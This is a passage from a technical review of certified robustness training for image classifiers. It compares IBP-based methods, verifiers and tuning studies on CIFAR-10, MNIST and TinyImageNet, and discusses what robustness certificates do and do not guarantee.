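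MTL-IBP and the related losses can also work well with little pressure on the interval bounds. For 2/255, De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-offs with α at about 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and near 0.1 for Exp-IBP. For 8/255, the best values were around 0.5 for all three. Even a coefficient of 0.01 can have a substantial effect, because the IBP loss is very large when the bounds are loose. If the lowest IBP bound on any margin is −100, the IBP loss for ten classes lies between 100 and 102.3. With α = 0.01, it adds about 1 to the MTL-IBP loss, which is substantial next to the loss of 2.3 from random guessing.

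### Five training methods compared

Mao and colleagues also measured tightness for five training methods on CIFAR-10, using a four-layer convolutional network from earlier work on COLT and IBP-R.

| Radius | Method | Tightness τ | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | not certified |
| 2/255 | COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
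| 2/255 | SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| 8/255 | PGD | 0.007 | 69.3 | not certified |
| 8/255 | COLT | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from the literature. "Not certified" means that Mao and colleagues didn't run a verifier on the PGD-trained networks, not that certification failed.

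At a radius of 2/255, IBP-R had the highest certified accuracy with a tightness of only 0.033, which means that IBP overestimates the network's real response about 30-fold. By the sign rule, the network is nearly as far from exact bounds as one with random weights. IBP training gave by far the tightest network, but its certified accuracy was almost 11 percentage points lower. High tightness is therefore not necessary at this radius for certified accuracy that is good by the standards of certified training.

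At 8/255, the order is reversed. The two tightest networks certified 31.2% and 31.0% of images, while COLT and IBP-R stayed below 28%. The 0.2-point gap between SABR and IBP is smaller than the usual variation between training runs, so it is too small to show which is better. But SABR's standard accuracy was six points higher at almost the same tightness, so τ doesn't determine standard accuracy either, even though standard accuracy fell with every increase in tightness in the table at both radii.

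The comparison is imperfect because the published results may rest on different training and verification settings, and even the figures for COLT vary. Müller and colleagues give its certified accuracy as 60.5% at 2/255 and 27.5% at 8/255. Using these figures doesn't change the ranking, but using a different network might. On the standard CNN7 at 2/255, SABR was about two points ahead of IBP-R. SABR's constraint on the weights probably harms a small network more, since Müller and colleagues found that narrow networks are easier to over-regularise. The low value for IBP at 2/255 is less likely to depend on the choice of network, because plain IBP is also well behind on CNN7.

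The table also does not show whether a network needs any more tightness than adversarial training provides. COLT and IBP-R gave values roughly 8 to 33 times those of PGD, and Mao and colleagues suggest that this slight increase may help certification. The increase may also be a side effect, since IBP-R directly reduces the number of ReLUs that can change sign, which makes verification easier whether or not τ rises. Adversarial training can itself tighten interval bounds in absolute terms. De Palma, Durand and colleagues found that the IBP loss of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks fell as the attack used more steps, which they link to stronger attacks making networks more nearly linear around each image.

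### What the verifier changes

Whether a network with loose IBP bounds can be certified as robust depends on the verifier. In a linear network with τ = 0.033, IBP certifies an input only if the margin is at least about 30 times the largest change that a perturbation can cause. A complete verifier certifies the input whenever the margin is larger than that change.

Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with λ between 0.0125 and 1 and checked the first 1,000 test images with three verifiers: IBP, DeepPoly (which gives the same bounds as CROWN) and MN-BaB, a complete verifier that combines multi-neuron relaxations with branch and bound. At λ = 1, which is plain IBP training, all three certified about the same share of images. As λ fell, the share certified by IBP dropped quickly, even though training still used interval bounds, and the share certified by DeepPoly dropped more slowly.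 The share certified by MN-BaB rose at first, because the networks were becoming more accurate, and fell only when λ was so small that too many robust images could no longer be certified.

Someone who verified these networks only with IBP would conclude that λ should be close to 1 and that certified accuracy needs tight bounds. Verifying the same networks with MN-BaB leads to the opposite conclusion over much of the range of λ. This also explains why the advantage of loose networks appeared only once complete verifiers could handle networks of this size.

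More precise bounds help some networks more than others. Müller and colleagues compared the loss under interval bounds with the loss under DeepPoly bounds for an IBP-trained network and a SABR-trained one (λ = 0.05). On the full region, DeepPoly considerably lowered the loss of the SABR-trained network but not that of the IBP-trained one, as expected, since the IBP-trained network's interval bounds are already tight.

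Complete verifiers can handle low tightness because they split the problem into subproblems. Once no ReLU in a subproblem can switch, the network is linear there, and CROWN is exact on linear networks however low τ is. The difficulty is the number of splits needed to reach that point, or to get close enough for a proof, which depends on how many ReLUs can switch.

Müller and colleagues counted these unstable ReLUs at 2/255, using interval bounds on the hidden neurons.

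| Training | Active on the unperturbed image (%) | Unstable over the region (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2 | 1.18 |
| SABR | 35.9 | 3.67 |
| PGD | 36.5 | 65.5 |

SABR leaves about three times as many unstable ReLUs as IBP, but still few enough for branch and bound to work well. It also keeps almost as many ReLUs active as adversarial training, so it restores much of the capacity lost in IBP training. The count of unstable ReLUs for PGD is probably too high, because loose interval bounds make many ReLUs look unstable when their inputs never change sign. The estimate that about 1% of ReLUs are unstable, which supports using local tightness as a measure, therefore holds for IBP training but not for every method in the comparison.

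Low tightness can also slow a complete verifier down, because it needs the range of each hidden neuron before it can decide where to split, and loose ranges create unnecessary work. De Palma and colleagues reduce this work by first computing the ranges with IBP, then using a more precise method to refine them for the ReLUs that still appear unstable.

A larger perturbation radius makes more ReLUs unstable, and each unstable ReLU can double the number of possible subproblems. Branch and bound is therefore less effective at larger radii, where De Palma and colleagues found that larger values of α work better. At 8/255, MTL-IBP with α = 0.5 reached 34.61% certified accuracy with IBP as the only verifier. Its best result with branch and bound, under a limit of 30 minutes per image, was 35.44%, only 0.83 percentage points higher. Complete verification also added little to the certified accuracy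 of the original IBP-trained networks at this radius.

Verification difficulty may not fully explain why COLT and IBP-R fall behind at 8/255. Some of the images that they fail to certify could be robust but too hard to prove, while others may have real adversarial examples. Accuracy under attack would put an upper limit on the number of robust but unproven images, but the comparison of the five methods doesn't include it. If most of the uncertified images are robust, a faster verifier would raise the certified accuracy of these networks with loose bounds without retraining. If most have adversarial examples, better verifiers would not close the gap, and the pressure that IBP puts on the weights must also be making the networks more robust.

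## How much accuracy certified training costs

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the IBP-trained networks in the literature misclassify about half of all unaltered test images. Robust classifiers lose some accuracy whatever the training method, and badly chosen training settings lower it further, so this error rate alone doesn't show how much of the loss is due to IBP itself.

### What could cause the loss

Robustness itself lowers accuracy on unaltered images because some useful features of an image are smaller than the perturbation. Suppose one feature identifies the class 95% of the time but differs by only 0.02 between classes, while another is right 80% of the time and differs by 0.5. At ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker can always make the first feature indicate the wrong class. A classifier that relies on it is right 95% of the time on unaltered images but 0% of the time under attack. A robust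 classifier has to use the second feature, so its accuracy is 80% however it was trained and verified.

IBP also restricts the signs of paths through the network, and only experiments can show how much accuracy is lost as a result in networks of realistic size. An adversarially trained network loses standard accuracy to robustness but not to provability, so if a certified network of the same architecture is about as accurate under attack, the difference in their standard accuracy estimates the loss due to provability. Retraining with the same method and better settings shows how much of a reported loss came from poor tuning. Certified networks that don't rely on interval bounds can show whether the remaining loss is specific to IBP.

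### Tuning for the whole trade-off

Most papers report a single network per method and benchmark, and Kaulen and colleagues argue that this makes their results hard to compare. Every method has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. Some researchers tuned for certified accuracy alone, others for the sum of the two, and most didn't say what they tuned for. Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's whole Pareto front.

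They ran 300 trials per method and benchmark, 100 from each of three random seeds, and trained a CNN7 from scratch in each trial. The search covered both general settings, such as the learning rate, and method-specific ones. After ten random trials, a statistical model predicted standard and certified accuracy for untried settings, and the search chose the settings most likely to enlarge the area under the front. They limited the search to networks above minimum accuracies, for example 60% standard and 40% certified at 2/255.

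Complete verification of every network would have taken too long, so the search used certified accuracies from incomplete methods up to CROWN. A complete verifier then checked only the networks on the resulting front, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The two kinds of verification ranked the networks on each front very similarly at 8/255, but at 2/255 the rank correlation for MTL-IBP was only 0.33. The search may therefore have missed some good MTL-IBP networks whose bounds are too loose for incomplete verification.

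The table shows the two ends of each front, with standard accuracy before certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Method | Highest standard accuracy | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
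| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
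| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

The standard accuracy lost to IBP training depends on the perturbation radius and on how much certified accuracy the network keeps. At a radius of 2/255, an IBP-trained network can gain 6.1 points of standard accuracy by giving up 1.7 points of certified accuracy. At 8/255, it can gain 11.2 points by giving up 7.0.

At the two small radii, Kaulen and colleagues find that SABR gives the best standard accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy. The results for SABR are convincing because one SABR network at 2/255, with 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy, beats on both measures the MTL-IBP network with the highest standard accuracy. MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy is 1.8 points on TinyImageNet but only 0.12 on CIFAR-10, well within the variation between training runs.

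At 8/255, the best certified accuracies of all four methods are within one percentage point of each other, and every method has networks on the joint front. Plain IBP and CROWN-IBP are the best choices at this radius when standard accuracy matters more, and SABR and MTL-IBP are the best when certified accuracy matters more.

### Which earlier conclusions survive

The main earlier attempt at a fair comparison was CTBench, a library and benchmark that Mao, Balauca and Vechev published in 2025. They implemented the methods in one codebase and tuned them only for certified accuracy, using grid search with up to 250 runs per benchmark. The next table compares the CTBench results on CIFAR-10 with networks that Kaulen and colleagues picked from their own fronts for the comparison, again with standard accuracy first.

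| Radius | Method | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
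| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

The new search confirms CTBench's suggestion that the methods converge to the same certified accuracy at 8/255. In CTBench, IBP had 5.8 points less standard accuracy than MTL-IBP at this radius, with almost the same certified accuracy, but most of that gap was due to tuning. Another network on the new IBP front reaches 52.59% standard and 35.09% certified accuracy, only 1.6 points less standard accuracy than MTL-IBP.

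At 2/255, IBP's best certified accuracy is 8.6 points below MTL-IBP's, and 300 trials did not improve on the value CTBench had already found. IBP's standard accuracy, however, depends heavily on tuning. Shi and colleagues had reported 66.84% standard and 52.85% certified accuracy, while the new front includes a network with 75.26% and 54.29%. A reader of the older result would have overestimated IBP's loss of standard accuracy by more than eight points.

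CROWN-IBP gained most from the search. Kaulen and colleagues report that its standard accuracy at 2/255 improved by nearly six points over the best earlier results. The gain over CTBench is larger, at about ten points. One network on the new front has the same certified accuracy as CTBench's, 57.11%, with a standard accuracy of 77.69%.

Networks trained in the new library with previously published settings gave results close to the published ones, so different code doesn't explain these gains. Luck may explain part of them, because Kaulen and colleagues, like most earlier researchers, chose their settings by performance on the test images. If ten settings are equally good and their results vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best result will exceed the average by about 0.8 points. When the researchers retrained networks with the chosen settings and three seeds, some networks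 on the supposed front were worse than others on both measures.

To measure this inflation, they repeated the search on CIFAR-10, choosing the settings on a held-out fifth of the training images. The resulting fronts were worse than the original ones at every point at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance, though part of the difference may come from training on fewer images. Improvements of about a point in this literature therefore mean little, but luck in choosing settings cannot explain gains of eight or ten points.

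### The settings that steer the trade-off

Much of IBP's improvement comes from κ, Gowal and colleagues' weight on the ordinary loss. Shi and colleagues and CTBench had trained on the IBP loss alone after a short warm-up. The new search restored the ordinary loss, and the best networks keep a substantial share of it until the end of training. Kaulen and colleagues publish the settings of three networks for each method and radius, and the table gives the range of each main setting across those three. Their tables appear to list the final κ as a fraction of its starting value, so the κ ranges here are products of the two.

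| Setting | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP: final weight κ on the ordinary loss | 0.18–0.89 | 0.46–0.72 |
| SABR: subselection ratio λ | 0.012–0.029 | 0.31–0.50 |
| MTL-IBP: weight α on the IBP loss | 0.001–0.002 | 0.22–0.50 |
| CROWN-IBP: final weight β on the CROWN bound | 0.87–1 | 0–0.06 |

At 2/255, the final κ falls from 0.89 to 0.51 to 0.18 as certified accuracy rises along the IBP front. At 8/255, the training radius matters as well. The two IBP networks with the highest certified accuracies have almost the same κ, but one was trained at 8/255 and the other at nearly 12/255. The network trained at the larger radius has higher certified accuracy (35.35% versus 32.83%) and lower standard accuracy (50.98% versus 56.87%), although other settings also differed.

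SABR and MTL-IBP need far more weight on interval bounds at 8/255 than at 2/255. Their best values reach 0.5, the highest the search allowed, so larger ones might work better. This explains why the methods converge at the larger radius. They differ in how they mix adversarial training with IBP, and this difference matters less when IBP makes up much of the mixture.

The values of β show a similar pattern for more precise bounds. In earlier experiments, mostly at large radii, moving from CROWN to IBP bounds during training gave better results. The search also selects this schedule at 8/255, but at 2/255 it keeps most or all of the weight on the CROWN bound. When we compare the models with the highest certified accuracy on each front at 2/255, CROWN-IBP beats plain IBP by five points of certified accuracy and seven points of standard accuracy. Plain IBP training therefore loses some accuracy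 at this radius because its bound is less precise than necessary.

Such a large search isn't always needed. Kaulen and colleagues also took published settings for MTL-IBP and varied only α, trying 20 values. The result was competitive with the full search, which did better only at 2/255. But someone had already tuned the other settings by hand.

### The price of a proof

Melis and colleagues provide a direct comparison between adversarially trained and certified networks of the same architecture. Their method, AD-CERT, uses a CNN7 from adversarial training as a teacher. A second CNN7, the student, learns to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the unaltered one, while an IBP loss makes the student provable:

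$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Its gradient equals that of adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the student has a finite target. If the teacher gives "truck" a probability of 0.8 and "car" 0.1, the ideal difference between their logits is ln 8, or about 2.1. With hard labels, a larger difference always lowers the loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the objective smoother.

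In the next table, "under attack" means accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Teacher: standard | Teacher: under attack | Student: standard | Student: under attack | Student: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 | 98.97 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
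| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

On CIFAR-10, the student loses 9.5 points of standard accuracy at 2/255 and almost 20 at 8/255. These losses come mainly from making robustness provable with current methods. Robustness alone can't explain them, because the teacher is also more accurate than the student under attack. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain most of them, since the students are among the best certified networks known.

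Robustness also lowers standard accuracy substantially. As the perturbation radius grows from 2/255 to 8/255, the teacher, trained without interval bounds, loses 15 points of standard accuracy, while the student loses 25.5. More than half of the student's decline therefore also occurs in adversarial training. This split is only approximate, because another adversarially trained teacher, in a separate experiment at 8/255, reached 78.95% standard accuracy and 42.48% under attack. Using that teacher for the comparison would attribute less of the loss to robustness and more to provability.

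The complete verifier failed to prove the original teacher robust on any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero, but ten failures are statistically compatible with a certified accuracy of up to about 26%. Without proofs, the teacher could be much less robust than it seems, though AutoAttack is strong enough to make this improbable.

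A better verifier would barely raise the student's certified accuracy at 8/255, because less than 1% of the test images resist the attack but lack a proof of robustness. The accuracy loss at 8/255 therefore comes from the trained network rather than the final verification. At 2/255, the share of images that resist the attack but lack a proof is larger, at 3.3%.

### Certified training against attacks

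If IBP only made networks easier to verify while making them less robust, adversarial training should always give higher accuracy under attack. De Palma and colleagues tested this in their study of certified training for empirical robustness (accuracy under strong attacks). They trained CNN7 with either plain IBP or adversarial training, which used PGD attacks of five or ten steps, on the same 160-epoch schedule. The table shows mean percentage accuracy under AutoAttack over five runs.

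| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 29.43 | 21.72 | 16.73 | 3.78 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14 | 21.13 | 15.14 | 6.15 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32 | 18.19 | 11.47 | 5.52 |

IBP does clearly worse than ten-step PGD at 8/255, about the same at 16/255 and better at 24/255. The gap at 8/255 is somewhat exaggerated because the IBP networks there reached only 29% certified accuracy, six points less than the best-tuned ones. On large perturbations of CIFAR-10, IBP's restrictions on the weights seem to make networks more robust as well as easier to verify. This advantage disappears on CIFAR-100, where De Palma and colleagues think the larger number of classes makes the trade-off worse.

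Interval bounds can also stabilise cheaper adversarial training. Training on single-step attacks sometimes suffers from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks. Adding an IBP term with Exp-IBP prevented this in the settings where it occurred. So did ForwAbs, a penalty that De Palma and colleagues designed to cost only one extra pass through the network. It adds up the entries of

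$$2\varepsilon\,\big|W^{(L)}\big|\cdots\big|W^{(1)}\big|\,\mathbf{1},$$

which are the widths of the layer-wise box of a deep linear network with the same weights. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, ForwAbs raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.2% to 14.4%. A strong penalty on the absolute size of individual weights didn't shrink the IBP loss in the same way, so the effect depends on how the weights combine along paths.

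The benefits depend on architecture. In an 18-layer residual network, the IBP loss at initialization was more than 10¹⁰ times that of the plain convolutional networks, and certified training was less competitive with multi-step attacks. Overall, these results make IBP a better defence than its reputation suggests, but tuning for accuracy under attack at the largest radii considerably reduced standard accuracy.

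CTBench reported that certified methods outperformed multi-step PGD even at a radius of 8/255. De Palma and colleagues found that this depended on the strength of the attack used in PGD training. At that radius, Exp-IBP reached 38.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than PGD training with five steps but less than with ten.

### Certificates without interval training

ℓ∞-distance networks avoid the growth of interval bounds through their architecture. Each neuron computes the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a learned vector w, plus a bias:

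$$h(x) = \|x - w\|_\infty + b .$$

By the triangle inequality, changing every coordinate of x by at most ε changes h by at most ε. The same bound holds at every later layer, including the logits, so any margin above 2ε guarantees robustness, regardless of depth. SortNet, by Zhang and colleagues, generalises this design. Its neurons sort their shifted inputs by absolute value and take a weighted sum. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the same guarantee holds.

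In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet has 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its standard accuracy is close to AD-CERT's, but its certified accuracy is 4.5 points higher and only 1.6 points below the adversarially trained teacher's accuracy under attack. So the limit of about 36% certified accuracy that ReLU networks have reached at this radius doesn't come from the data. But SortNet's standard accuracy is still almost 19 points below the teacher's, so replacing interval training doesn't eliminate the loss of standard accuracy that comes with certification.

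SortNet has no such advantage at smaller radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it reaches 67.72% standard and 56.94% certified accuracy, about the same as plain IBP. Limiting every neuron's sensitivity is presumably too strict when the perturbation is small and a complete verifier can handle more flexible networks.

In *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) start from an adversarially trained ReLU network instead. They replace some unstable ReLUs with linear functions γx + ω and then continue adversarial training. A linear function needs no relaxation, so each replacement removes a source of imprecision. They choose neurons that are often unstable, with wide intervals and large weights into the next layer.

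They tested the method on a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| Training | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.13 | 36.70 | not reported |
| Linearity grafting | 73.16 | 51.60 | 39 |
| IBP | 61.47 | 49.50 | 77 |
| MTL-IBP | 71.52 | 57.00 | 183 |

Grafting lowered standard accuracy by seven points and raised certified accuracy by 15 points, without any loss based on interval bounds. Making a network provably robust can therefore reduce its standard accuracy even without IBP training. Grafting kept far more standard accuracy than IBP did, which is consistent with the finding that plain IBP restricts networks more than necessary at small radii. Its two-point lead over IBP in certified accuracy is less certain, because Han and Kim verified only the first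 1,000 test images, which gives a sampling error of about 1.6 points. At 8/255, their best version reached only 21.4% certified accuracy.

Their explanation is that grafting lowers the local Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the output can change within the region. They state this as a lemma for any linear function with a slope of at most 1, but the lemma is false for the true constant. In the two-unit network with margin 0.5 + h₁ − h₂, the hidden units cancel, so the constant is 0. Replacing h₂ with x/2 changes the margin to 0.5 + |x|/2 and raises the constant to 0.5. The claim is more plausible for computed upper bounds on the constant, because fixing a slope between 0 and 1 removes the uncertainty about whether the ReLU is active.

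### The best results so far

Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT as the best method for ReLU networks in all five settings, but they compare it with CTBench and not with the newer search. The highest certified accuracies in these studies come from different methods.

| Benchmark | Method | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25 | 98.53 |
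| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 98.52 | 94.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75 | 30.67 |

On MNIST at 0.3, AD-CERT is only 0.02 points behind plain IBP in certified accuracy and has slightly higher standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-DIST reaches 81.55% standard and 64.60% certified accuracy. Like AD-CERT, it learns from an adversarially trained teacher, but it copies the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-DIST with their own teacher and AD-CERT's settings, its certified accuracy was 59.80%, though they acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. The two CC-DIST results differ by almost five points, which is more than most claimed advances at this radius.

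### What a certificate secures

A deployed classifier has no labels to check its predictions against, unlike one in a benchmark test. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that its certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class. The certificate doesn't show that the prediction is correct or that the input is unaltered, and adversarial examples can receive certificates too.

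A certificate still provides useful protection against an attacker who is limited to ε. If the classifier receives an altered image and certifies its prediction at radius ε, the original image lies within the certified region and would have received the same prediction. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, and it doesn't help if the original prediction was wrong. Wrong predictions are common at large radii. The IBP network with 35.35% certified accuracy at 8/255 misclassifies 49% of unaltered images, and a user can't tell a certified mistake from a certified correct answer.

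The guarantee also covers only the kind of change that the verifier considered. Rotating or shifting an image slightly can change many pixels by far more than 8/255, so an ℓ∞ certificate usually doesn't cover it. Cullen and colleagues warn that users who hear of a "guarantee" may neglect other security measures. They also advise against publishing certificates, because an attacker who knows which regions contain no adversarial examples can search more efficiently elsewhere.
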